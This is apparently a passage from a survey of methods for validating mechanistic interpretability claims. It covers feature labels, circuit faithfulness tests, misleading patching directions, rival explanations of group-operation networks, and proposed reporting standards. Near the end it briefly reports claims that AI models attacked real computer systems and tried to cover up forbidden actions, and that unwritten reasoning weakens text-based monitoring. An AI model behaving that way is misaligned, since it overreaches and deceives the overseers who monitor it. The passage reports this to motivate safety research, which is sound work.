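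Restricting maps to linear functions does not remove the problem either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for the "carry" in two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B (*Parasite Features*, 2026). In 27 + 64, the last digits add up to more than 9, so the algorithm carries a 1 and outputs 91. If the algorithm is instead given the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, it should output 81. Rotations had failed to locate this variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map found a two-dimensional part of the model's activity where swapping in activity from another sum often produced the predicted answer.

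The researchers then removed those two dimensions. The model's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. According to the paper, the map had joined two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes sums with a carry from sums without, and another that shifts the answer by ten. The paper acknowledges that other parts of the model may have compensated for the removal, so the small drop is not conclusive. Still, the removal test raised a doubt that the interchange test alone would not have raised.

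*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. That requires a further claim, which assigns each variable its own part of the network's activity.

### Labels for features and neurons

Researchers usually describe a feature or neuron with a phrase, such as "US cities", which a language model often writes for them. A phrase is vaguer than an algorithm, but we can still test three things that it may imply:

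- *Prediction:* the label predicts when the feature is active.
- *Coverage:* the feature is active whenever the concept is present.
- *Effect:* altering the feature changes the model's behaviour as the label implies.

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher tests the label of the "US cities" feature described earlier, which stays inactive on New York and Los Angeles. The researcher collects 50 passages on which the feature is active and 50 random passages on which it is inactive, and asks a language model to tell them apart using only the label. If 48 of the active passages mention a US city and none of the random ones do, the model can sort 98 of the 100 correctly. The researcher then collects 100 passages that mention US cities and finds the feature active on only 60. The label passes the prediction test but fails on coverage. The failure did not show up in the first sample because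 random passages seldom mention a US city.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recommend checking a feature's recall, the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature is active. They also recommend intervening on the model to test whether feature absorption explains the misses.

A label can score perfectly on prediction and coverage and still fail on effect. *Parasite Features* describes a hypothetical neuron, added to a language model, that outputs −1 when a sentence's subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, but has no outgoing connections. "Gender of the subject" describes the neuron's activity exactly, but changing that activity has no effect on the model's output.

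Trained networks also contain information that they do not appear to use. Geiger and colleagues trained classifiers, called *probes*, to read the relation between two noun phrases from BERT's activity. The probes succeeded at nearly every location tested, but in interchange interventions the information affected the answer as predicted at only a few. The "state" neurons in Llama may be a similar case, since their descriptions fitted the question about Dallas but altering the neurons did not change the top answer.

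Conversely, *Parasite Features* reports directions in trained models that change a verb from singular to plural when a researcher pushes the activity along them, although that activity does not normally differ between singular and plural inputs. The label "plural" would pass the effect test and fail the other two.

| Part and label | Prediction | Coverage | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature that misses New York: "US cities" | Pass | Fail | Untested |
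| Neuron without outgoing connections: "gender of the subject" | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Direction that only steers the verb: "plural" | Fail | Fail | Pass |

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested explanations by ablating single neurons in GPT-2 XL. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, point out that this work relied on the unstated assumption that a single neuron is the right unit for a causal test. If several neurons carry a concept together, ablating one might have little effect even though its label is accurate.

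Many recent scores for descriptions measure only prediction, including the neuron scores in *Sparse Transformer* and the scores in Heap and colleagues' comparison of trained and randomised networks. Neither result shows how often the neurons or features fail to activate when their concepts are present, or what happens when someone alters them.

Korznikov and colleagues used scores that come closer to covering all three tests, but they scored whole dictionaries rather than individual labels. Their handicapped autoencoders also did almost as well as ordinary ones. A label therefore still needs its own tests, even if it comes from a dictionary with good average scores.

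The effect test is the hardest to specify, because a label such as "US cities" describes what the feature responds to, not what the model does with it. In Ameisen and colleagues' experiment on 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the 6 gave an answer ending in 8, as in 9 + 9. The same reasoning predicts an answer ending in 2 when the features for the 9 are suppressed, but the model gave 91. Both results count as successes if a researcher only requires the answer to change, but the second is a failure if the researcher writes down the expected last digit beforehand, as an interchange intervention requires.

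## What a passed test does not show about the mechanism

When a circuit passes an ordinary faithfulness test, the natural conclusion is that the intact model uses it. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The circuit reproduces the behaviour under the test.
2. The test leaves the retained parts working as they normally do.
3. No different circuit does equally well.
4. The metric captures the behaviour.

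A good score shows only that the circuit reproduces the behaviour on the prompts tested. Concluding that the model uses this circuit to produce the behaviour requires *identification assumptions*, conditions that must hold for an experimental result to support a claim about the mechanism. Some researchers want papers to disclose these assumptions. The conclusion also assumes that some small circuit produces the behaviour. If most of the model's parts contribute, even the best small circuit is only an approximation.

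### Whether the retained parts work normally

During the test, heads in the circuit receive some of their inputs from ablated parts of the model, so they may not compute what they normally do. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this *context distortion* in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They suspected that a circuit could score well because it works well with the artificial inputs, even if another circuit matches the model better.

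To find out, they compared pairs of circuits of equal size on fourteen tasks. Four tasks used trained language models with published circuits, and ten used artificial models whose circuits are known. They measured each circuit's faithfulness as its KL divergence from the intact model on 100 prompts, under resampling, mean ablation or zero ablation. Its behaviour score was the share of 100 other prompts on which it gave the same answer as the intact model, always under resampling. For the task on ranges of years, the behaviour score was instead the share on which the predicted year came after the starting year. Faithfulness *misranks* a pair if the circuit with the better faithfulness score has the lower behaviour score.

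Geng and colleagues first made circuits by replacing some components of a published or known circuit with random ones from outside it, without using a discovery method. On the year-range task, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of circuit pairs under resampling but 53.4% under zero ablation, which is close to chance. In the zero-ablation errors, the circuit that faithfulness favoured had a behaviour score on average 25.5 percentage points lower than the other circuit's. On one of the artificial models, faithfulness under zero ablation misranked the known circuit and an edited one in 72% of comparisons.

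They then compared circuits that four automated methods had found in the trained language models, pairing only circuits from the same method:

| Discovery method | Pairs misranked under resampling | Average shortfall in behaviour score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| The same with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP (trains a mask over the edges) | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

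These shortfalls are small. With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is one prompt, so chance probably explains some of the errors. The rates also describe the pools of circuits that Geng and colleagues built, in which the same circuit appears in many pairs, and are not estimates of how often a published circuit is the wrong choice.

It is also hard to say which circuit is "worse", because resampling feeds artificial inputs to a circuit too. When both scores come from resampling, a misranked pair shows that KL divergence and answer agreement can rank circuits differently, but not that ablation distorted anything. When faithfulness comes from zero ablation, a misranked pair may show only that different circuits score well under the two ablations. For example, the X-Proportion edge belongs to the circuit under one ablation but not the other. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit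 can match the model's answers without being its mechanism.

Their final experiment tested for distortion more directly. They selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts, then restored the intact model's signals on some connections outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. In 96 of the 100 pairs, the circuit with the higher behaviour score then also had the better KL divergence on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

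The search allowed up to 50 random attempts per pair, and the restored signals may supply information the circuit could not have computed itself. The result would be weaker evidence if the same search overturned correct rankings just as easily. Still, it shows that a few inputs from outside two fixed circuits can change which one looks more faithful.

### A pathway that only the test activates

An intervention can also succeed through a hidden pathway, as in Liu and Chen's experiments. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction in a layer's activity instead of a whole component. The paper's toy network takes a number *x* and computes three hidden values, *h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₃ = *x*. Its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x*. In normal runs the output comes entirely from *h*₃, because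 *h*₁ has no connection to the output and *h*₂ is always 0.

The next table shows a run on the input 1, with replacement values from a run on the input 5:

| What the researcher replaces | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *h*₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| *h*₁ and *h*₂ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last row shows a patch along the diagonal direction between *h*₁ and *h*₂. The patch changes their sum from 1 to 5 but keeps their difference at 1, so *h*₁ becomes 3 and *h*₂ becomes 2. This makes *h*₂ active, which never happens in a normal run, and the output changes to 5 as if the diagonal direction carried the input.

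Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They searched an MLP layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the task from this layer. Patching the best direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after the same removal.

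In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion" and argue that *h*₃, the value through which the toy network produces its output, would also fail the removal check. Raising *h*₃ by 2 while lowering *h*₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the *h*₃ direction cannot affect the output. If we remove that part and patch with what remains, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

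That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than the unit length that Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires. If we rescale the vector to unit length, the output is 5 again, but it is also 5 if we start from the misleading diagonal direction. The check cannot distinguish the two starting directions in this network because there is only one output, so the removal leaves the same single direction in both cases. The check is more informative in GPT-2 small, where it removed about 70% of one patch's effect and less than 10% of the other's.

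Both sides agree that the toy network has more than one valid description. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the coordinates gives the diagonal direction the role that *h*₃ had. They add that a similar redescription of a real model would have to combine activity from different components.

### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how many explanations can pass the same tests, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several algorithms compute XOR, such as one that checks for "A or B, but not both" and another that checks for "A without B, or B without A".

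Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each of these circuits, they asked which logic gates its neurons could be computing, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations. They also started from two algorithms, searched for neurons that passed every interchange intervention, and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

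The count of 85 probably overstates the disagreement. It includes every subnetwork with perfect accuracy, so adding a useless edge to a circuit produces another one to count. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise Méloux and colleagues added, so it is an easy test. But preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to language models, but they think anyone who expects it to disappear at larger scales should explain why.

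### Conflicting accounts of group operations

Human researchers have also reached different explanations of the same kind of network. The network receives two elements of a mathematical group and must output the result of combining them, a task called *group composition*. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) gives modular addition as the standard example, such as 9 + 5 = 2 on a clock. In the disputed case, the elements were the 120 ways of reordering five objects, and combining two of them meant performing one after the other.

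Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same task and architecture but found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. In their account, the neurons sort reorderings into *cosets*, sets such as "all the reorderings that move object 1 to position 5". A neuron's two inputs cancel when the combined reordering is in a particular coset, and the pattern across many neurons identifies the answer. They argued that most of the earlier evidence also fitted this account.

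Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons combine. In the new account, the matrices permute a small set of vectors among themselves, which explains why the neurons show both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern.

To compare explanations, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues turned them into programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every pair of inputs. The program based on the coset explanation guaranteed no accuracy above 0% for any of 100 networks. The program based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time an exhaustive check takes. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and many of these did not fit the explanation. The researchers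 therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined.

A successful guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, because it covers every input and limits how much the unexplained details of the network could matter. Failing to get a guarantee is only weak evidence against the explanation, since whoever writes the program that computes the guarantee has to make choices that may be too pessimistic.

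These networks have a single hidden layer, and researchers can test them on every possible input. Lan and colleagues point out that both of the conflicting papers still passed peer review.

### Whether the metric captures the behaviour

A circuit can do better than another on several metrics and still have the lower behaviour score. Geng and colleagues also scored their circuits by logit difference and by the corresponding difference in probabilities. Among the circuits that automated methods had found in trained language models, the circuit with the lower behaviour score did better on all three metrics in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or about 8%. The shortfall in behaviour score was five percentage points or more in only 144 of these.

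The dispute over directions in GPT-2 small is partly about which metric to use. The patch that reduced the logit difference by 46.7% made the model choose the wrong name on only 4.2% of prompts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues take the 4.2% figure to mean that the patch failed to find any relevant structure, in which case there is no illusion to explain. They point out that the logit difference can halve without changing the model's choice, as it does when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the wrong name has the rest.

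Makelov and colleagues had defended the logit difference by arguing that several components often carry the same signal. A component that removes half of the model's preference matters even if it cannot change the answer alone, because three such components together would. The percentage of changed answers is the right measure for a claim about which name the model chooses, but it can miss a component that contributes to the choice.

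### Overlap with a published circuit

Researchers sometimes compare a new circuit with one that others have published. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a system that prunes GPT-2 small's edges, then applies it to behaviours outside its training set. As one check, Khadka counts how many of the heads named in earlier studies appear in the resulting circuits. The circuit for gendered pronouns contained all seven, and the one for subject–verb agreement contained eleven of twelve. Khadka takes this as evidence that a circuit captures the "real mechanism", because people found the original heads without using the system's reward.

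But GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and the pronoun circuit has 628 edges, so the circuit could contain all seven named heads along with many irrelevant ones. Khadka also ablated the circuits and compared their faithfulness with that of random circuits of the same size. Those checks are useful because they don't depend on the published circuit being right.

The published circuit may also reflect a different test, as the reference edges for the Tracr models did. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated whole heads, whereas Khadka replaces the signals on individual edges with those from a corrupted prompt.

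A new circuit can even match the model's behaviour more closely than the reference circuit does. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the published docstring circuit agreed with the intact model on 34% of prompts under resampling, while circuits from Edge-SP agreed on 37% on average. Penalising the Edge-SP circuits for differing from the published one would favour the less accurate description of the model's behaviour.

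Published descriptions of individual heads can also be unreliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in Pythia-160M that an earlier study had labelled a "previous-token head". On 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues tested an automated research agent, built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1, that ran experiments on the heads in known circuits and proposed a role for each. When they asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the types of head, their locations and their roles. An agent could therefore match the published account by recalling it, without discovering anything.

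To test whether the agent relied on this knowledge, they mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it was not working from memory alone. Below that level its accuracy hardly changed, either because it could still interpret the results or because it was partly relying on memory.

Haklay and colleagues suggest a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the model's output. The published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how cohesive groups of heads are under such swaps, while random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groupings therefore capture some real similarity between heads, but do not divide them sharply into types.

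### Predictions that could have failed

Scientists can rarely rule out every alternative explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the model will do and shows how to change it.

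The best defence of a circuit is therefore that it correctly predicted the model's behaviour under interventions or on inputs that were not used to find it. Wang and colleagues, for example, correctly predicted that repeating both names would cause errors. Each successful prediction eliminates any rival explanation that predicted something else. In the toy network, someone might claim that *h*₁ and *h*₂ carry the input to the output. That claim predicts that replacing both values will change the output, but the output stays the same.

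Testing on new inputs is especially important when researchers have fitted part of the explanation to data. In an experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that such a direction may only make the model return one particular answer. If it encoded location more generally, it should also work for landmarks the researchers had not used to find it.

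A prediction is most useful when rival explanations imply different results. Stander and colleagues reasoned that if their neurons detect whether two inputs cancel, ReLU must discard information by turning every negative sum into zero, so replacing it with the absolute value should improve the network. After the replacement, the network's average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix-multiplication account does not predict this improvement.

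Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account cannot describe, and got qualitatively similar results. The absolute-value experiment is therefore evidence against the matrix-multiplication explanation, but it does not establish the coset account, because a third explanation can fit the same result.

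## Proposed reporting standards and the objections to them

Most circuit papers don't state which premises their conclusions depend on. In 2026, several groups proposed remedies. Some want authors to list their assumptions or the choices behind their measurements. Others want to grade each claim, and one group wants reviewers to run the code.

### Listing the assumptions

Lin and Liu base their proposal on econometrics. An economist who claims that a training scheme raised wages cannot observe what the participants would have earned without it, so the paper has to say why another group is a fair comparison. Economists still argue about such assumptions, but readers can see which assumptions are in dispute.

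For interpretability papers that use causal language, Lin and Liu propose five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. Number the identification assumptions in a section of their own. For each one, say what it asserts, why it is plausible and what evidence supports it.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
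5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

Their abstract asks authors to stress only one assumption, but the fourth requirement covers every core assumption. That requirement is still easier to meet than it sounds, because an author can describe a possible counterexample without looking for an actual one.

The assumptions depend on the method. Lin and Liu pair the evidence that papers usually report with what it leaves untested:

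| Method | Usual evidence | Untested assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation patching | Patching a part changes the logit difference | The circuit includes every causal pathway, and patching does not activate a dormant one |
| Steering with sparse autoencoder features | Activating a feature changes the model's behaviour | The features are the model's own units and do not break down into smaller ones |
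| Causal abstraction | The network and the algorithm agree after swaps | The search found a real match, not an artefact of optimization |
| Probing followed by ablation | Ablating a location changes the model's behaviour | The concept is stored in that location, and the ablation removes all of it |

They then apply the protocol to Wang and colleagues' paper on indirect objects, which they say patched 10 heads, although the circuit has 26. Under the protocol, Wang and colleagues would have had to state the assumptions that the circuit includes every pathway for the task, that patching activates no parallel circuit, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Their greedy search had produced strong evidence against the first assumption, so the fifth requirement would also have required them to say how this evidence limits their conclusion. For example, they might have written that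 the circuit shows how some heads do the task but does not show that no other heads can do it.

### How often papers state them

One coder assessed ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing to find out how often papers already do this. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None included a test that could have refuted an assumption, though three had a partial sensitivity check. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without saying what else had to be true for the claim to hold, and three more used such a score with caveats. The other two, including Makelov and colleagues' paper on misleading directions, were written to show how such scores can fail.

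Two coders then assessed 30 papers and again found none with a dedicated section. They often disagreed about whether a paper had used a score in place of stated assumptions. If every disagreement is settled in the paper's favour, 19 papers did so, and the count rises to 26 if every one is settled against it. The lower count includes all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that the debate over misleading patches has made researchers who work on activation patching more careful.

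The audit has serious limits, most of which Lin and Liu acknowledge. They chose the papers deliberately, so the counts cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is. The coders of the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper has a section on assumptions, so finding none in 30 papers adds little to finding none in ten. The coders also agreed only weakly on some items. They gave the same answer on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions 57% of the time (Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu take this as further evidence that papers do not state their assumptions clearly, but unclear coding rules or too little information in the abstracts could equally explain it.

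*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) proposes that authors state what kind of causal evidence they have, which other explanations that evidence cannot rule out, and how far the claim extends. It also reports a similar audit, with AI models as raters. Most of the raters assessed 186 claims. One judged that 34% of them went beyond what the method could support, and another judged that 51% did. Overclaiming looks common in both audits, but neither gives a reliable rate.

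### Listing the choices

Sarpong and Commey ask for something more concrete. Their ten-item checklist covers methods that divide a prediction among the parts of the input, and it rests on five choices that any such method makes, openly or not:

- *Value function:* what does it mean for a feature to be absent?
- *Reference:* what is the input compared with?
- *Path:* along what route does the method move from the reference to the input?
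- *Perturbation distribution:* which altered inputs count as nearby?
- *Conservation rule:* what quantity does the method pass back through the network?

They argue that these choices often explain why methods disagree. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

The checklist excludes mechanistic interpretability, but circuit tests depend on similar choices. The reference input, for example, serves much the same purpose as the replacement value in an ablation. An author can report such choices without taking a position on causal inference, as in "We replaced each head's output with its mean over 100 prompts." Readers also need claims about the model, such as "patching activates no dormant pathway", but these may be false and are much harder for a reviewer to check.

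### Guidelines that stay open to revision

Lan and colleagues do not think anyone can write definitive rules yet. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms of particular claims, and use them to argue for or against draft guidelines. Such material already exists but is hard to find. For example, one researcher retested the indirect-object circuit with causal scrubbing and reported in a LessWrong comment that only fractions of the original logit differences remained, but was unsure how to interpret the numbers. On the proposed platform, someone else could take up that question. Software would also track which assumptions each claim depends on and alert people following a claim if one of its assumptions turned out to be false.

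To start the discussion, they offer four sample criteria for circuits:

- *Preservation:* the model still performs the task, within a tolerance set in advance, when its computation runs through the circuit.
- *Localisation:* altering the circuit produces the effect, and altering other parts does not.
- *Minimality:* the circuit contains nothing it could lose without performing worse.
- *Robustness:* the explanation still holds when the data changes.

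The first three criteria could favour an incomplete circuit. In the four-part toy network, where A3 and A4 can replace each other, the circuit {A1, A2, A3} meets all three criteria, but the circuit with all four parts fails on minimality. A conference that adopted these criteria unchanged would encourage authors to leave out redundant branches.

Lan and colleagues expect their examples to change, but they also suggest a reporting rule that does not depend on how the examples change. Authors would report their interventions, thresholds, datasets and code in a structured format so that an auditor could recompute the results.

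Two of the precedents they cite show why this difference matters. MIAME, published in 2001, lists the minimum information biologists should report about a microarray experiment so that others can interpret and reproduce it. GRADE, used in medicine, rates how certain a body of evidence is. Researchers could agree on a list like MIAME's while still disagreeing about what makes a circuit complete, but a rating system like GRADE would require them to decide which tests count.

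Their invented example of an audit involves both. A study claims to have found the components that a model uses to flag possible heart attacks. The auditors confirm that the prompts are sensible and reproduce the main plots. But the study measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors switch to the logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent", several components have no effect or the opposite effect, and they reject the central claim. A rule requiring authors to name their metric would have let readers notice the problem, but rejecting the claim also required judging that the logit difference was the right metric for it.

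### Grading the claim

Mechanistic Validity, a website last updated in May 2026 whose pages name no author, goes further and grades claims. It rejects single scores because two circuits with the same score can have quite different gaps in their evidence. In its *Verdicts* page, a claim can reach five grades:

| Verdict | What it adds to the previous grade |
| --- | --- |
| Proposed | A clearly defined claim, a measurement, and a prediction that could fail |
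| Causally suggestive | Ablating the named parts does more damage than ablating equally many random parts |
| Mechanistically supported | The parts are enough to produce the behaviour, affect it more than unrelated behaviours, and do so consistently |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the mechanism also appears on new prompts or in other model sizes |
| Validated | Every part's function is known, a new quantitative prediction has come true, and researchers have tested where the explanation stops working |

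Two verdicts lie outside this scale. A claim is "underdetermined" if the evidence fits rival explanations equally well, and "disconfirmed" if a specific prediction failed or the effect was an artefact. The weakest kind of evidence sets the grade, so a good result on one test cannot make up for a missing one. Each verdict also includes the strongest and weakest evidence, the experiment needed for the next grade, and the limits of the claim.

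Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* places most published findings, including the indirect-object circuit, in the second grade. For that grade, authors must name the ablation method, report its effect with a confidence interval, and report the effect of ablating the same number of random components. They must also give the intact model's score and say whether they tested sufficiency or specificity.

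The list is useful, but the grades are less convincing. A claim stays at the first grade unless removing the parts it names causes damage. A claim that names only A3 in the toy network could therefore never rise above that grade, because A4 takes over when A3 is removed. Wang and colleagues' 87% also does not count towards the second grade, because it comes from keeping the circuit and ablating the rest.

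The website is also inconsistent. Its *Verdicts* page lists an explanation of modular addition in a small transformer as "validated", while *The Five Validity Types* says that no published paper has reached that grade. The two pages also order the third and fourth grades differently. A sample verdict for the indirect-object circuit says that ablating its heads lowers the logit difference by 0.73, but then gives the absolute effect as 2.1 logits. It cites no source for either number, and it omits the confidence interval and the intact model's score, both of which the same page requires.

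Any grading system also needs a rule for interpreting failed tests. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes a standard for claims about whether models' explanations of themselves draw on the real causes of their behaviour. Under this standard, a positive result counts only if a control shows that the effect is specific to the proposed cause. A negative result supports only the verdict "not established", because the influence may travel by a pathway the experiment did not test. The same caution should apply to circuits. If ablating A3 has no effect, a paper can report that this ablation found no evidence of A3's involvement, but not that A3 plays no part.

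### Running the code

A list of assumptions is little help if the code doesn't do what the paper describes. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) object in *The Story is Not the Science* that peer reviewers mainly judge the text. They built MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents that compare a project's report with its code and data, rerun the experiments, and test whether the findings apply to new models or inputs. They tried it on 20 interpretability projects produced by AI agents (ten replications of published work and ten open-ended studies) and ten written by people.

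In one replication, the report gave a circuit's logit correlation as 0.66, but three reruns all produced a different value, and the replicated figure was 0.72. The research agent had calculated its number from only a subset of the examples, and a reader of the report could not have known that the score depended on that selection. In another project, code meant to check whether examples were valid only checked whether they appeared on a list.

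More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. Many of these failures were missing software packages or arrays of the wrong shape, so the figure does not measure how often findings were false. Bai and colleagues report that MechEvalAgent agreed with human evaluators on more than 80% of checks. It caught 67 of the 87 failures people had found and another 51 they had missed. Agreement dropped to about 45% when the system could not run the code. The human evaluators were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them assessed each project, so the study does not show how often two people would agree with each other.

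Rerunning an experiment can show that a paper used a different ablation from the one it describes, but not whether that ablation was right for the claim. Someone who reproduced Wang and colleagues' 87% by rerunning their code would still not know whether the proposed connections between heads matter.

### Adoption

Lin and Liu ask three of the main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, to add their protocol to the checklists that authors already complete. Neither they nor Lan and colleagues report that any conference or laboratory has adopted such a standard. Lan and colleagues write that the field has no widely accepted and consistently enforced approach, and their own platform has not yet attracted users.

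According to Bai and colleagues, leading conferences' checklists already cover statistical significance and the reproducibility of the main results. A circuit paper could satisfy both items with error bars and working code, and still report a "completeness" score without saying which test produced it. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark is perhaps the closest thing to a shared standard in use, because it scores all submissions on the same tasks with the same metrics. But it compares methods for finding circuits and does not check the explanations in papers.

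### Are standards premature?

One objection is that the field is too young for standards. Researchers still disagree about whether a complete circuit must include backup components that are normally inactive, and whether a minimal one may contain redundant parts. A standard that settled either question now might have to be reversed.

Methods also change quickly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The descriptions don't identify a circuit, so a checklist written for activation patching would hardly apply to them.

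Lan and colleagues reply that general approaches such as patching and steering are likely to last, much as good programming habits have outlasted particular tools. They add that early drafts would at least show where researchers disagree. Lin and Liu reply that they do not require a particular framework and only ask authors to state the assumptions their interventions already rely on.

These replies are a better defence of reporting than of grading. An author can state the replacement value, the metric and the token positions without taking a side in the argument about backups, but anyone setting a pass mark for completeness would have to take one. So would anyone writing a formal definition. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) gives axioms that a description must satisfy to count as a mechanistic interpretation, and applies them to a well-known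 earlier study and to a transformer trained on a logic problem. The axioms require the description to approximate the network's computation part by part. Researchers who want only to predict which ablations will disable a behaviour might reasonably accept a weaker standard.

### Will authors just fill in the boxes?

Authors might also meet a standard with stock phrases. Lin and Liu take this worry seriously, but they supply templates for authors to copy into their methods sections, which would make it easier to comply without thinking. They want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from boilerplate. That requires reviewers who know the methods well, and Lan and colleagues hope guidelines will help newcomers to the field, among others. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and want guidelines to be only one consideration among many.

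A better safeguard is to ask for results that authors can report only by doing the work, such as the score of random circuits of the same size, rather than statements they can copy, such as "we assume that patching activates no parallel circuit". Bugaud goes further in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (2026), suggesting that researchers derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and check it blind on models they had not used before. They would then intervene at several strengths, with controls. This makes empty compliance much harder, but it takes a lot of work, and it suits a mechanism expected to appear in many models better than a circuit found in only one.

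### Judging interpretability by its uses

Other researchers doubt that explanations need this kind of certification, because they think an explanation's usefulness is what matters. Lin and Liu answer that their protocol applies only to papers that make causal claims. An engineer can report what a tool does and how well it works without making a causal claim. Lan and colleagues point out that usefulness has to be measured too. If a researcher says a method steers a model well, readers need to know on which benchmark, and whether good results there have carried over to real use.

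Two leading laboratories have moved towards judging interpretability work by its usefulness. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress on proxy tasks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December. That team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. It now concentrates more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

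Lindsey describes full understanding as a long-term agenda but argues that safety work needs interpretability now, including better ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out why.

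This changes what the team works on first, but causal evidence is still just as necessary, because the investigations Lindsey describes often depend on which factors caused a model's decision, even if nobody uses a circuit to identify them.

Some researchers still defend the older aim. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* contrasts Nanda's position with that of Leo Gao, who wants circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Gao is betting that deeper understanding will carry over when models change, whereas a method tuned to today's models may not, so good results on current tasks cannot settle the disagreement.

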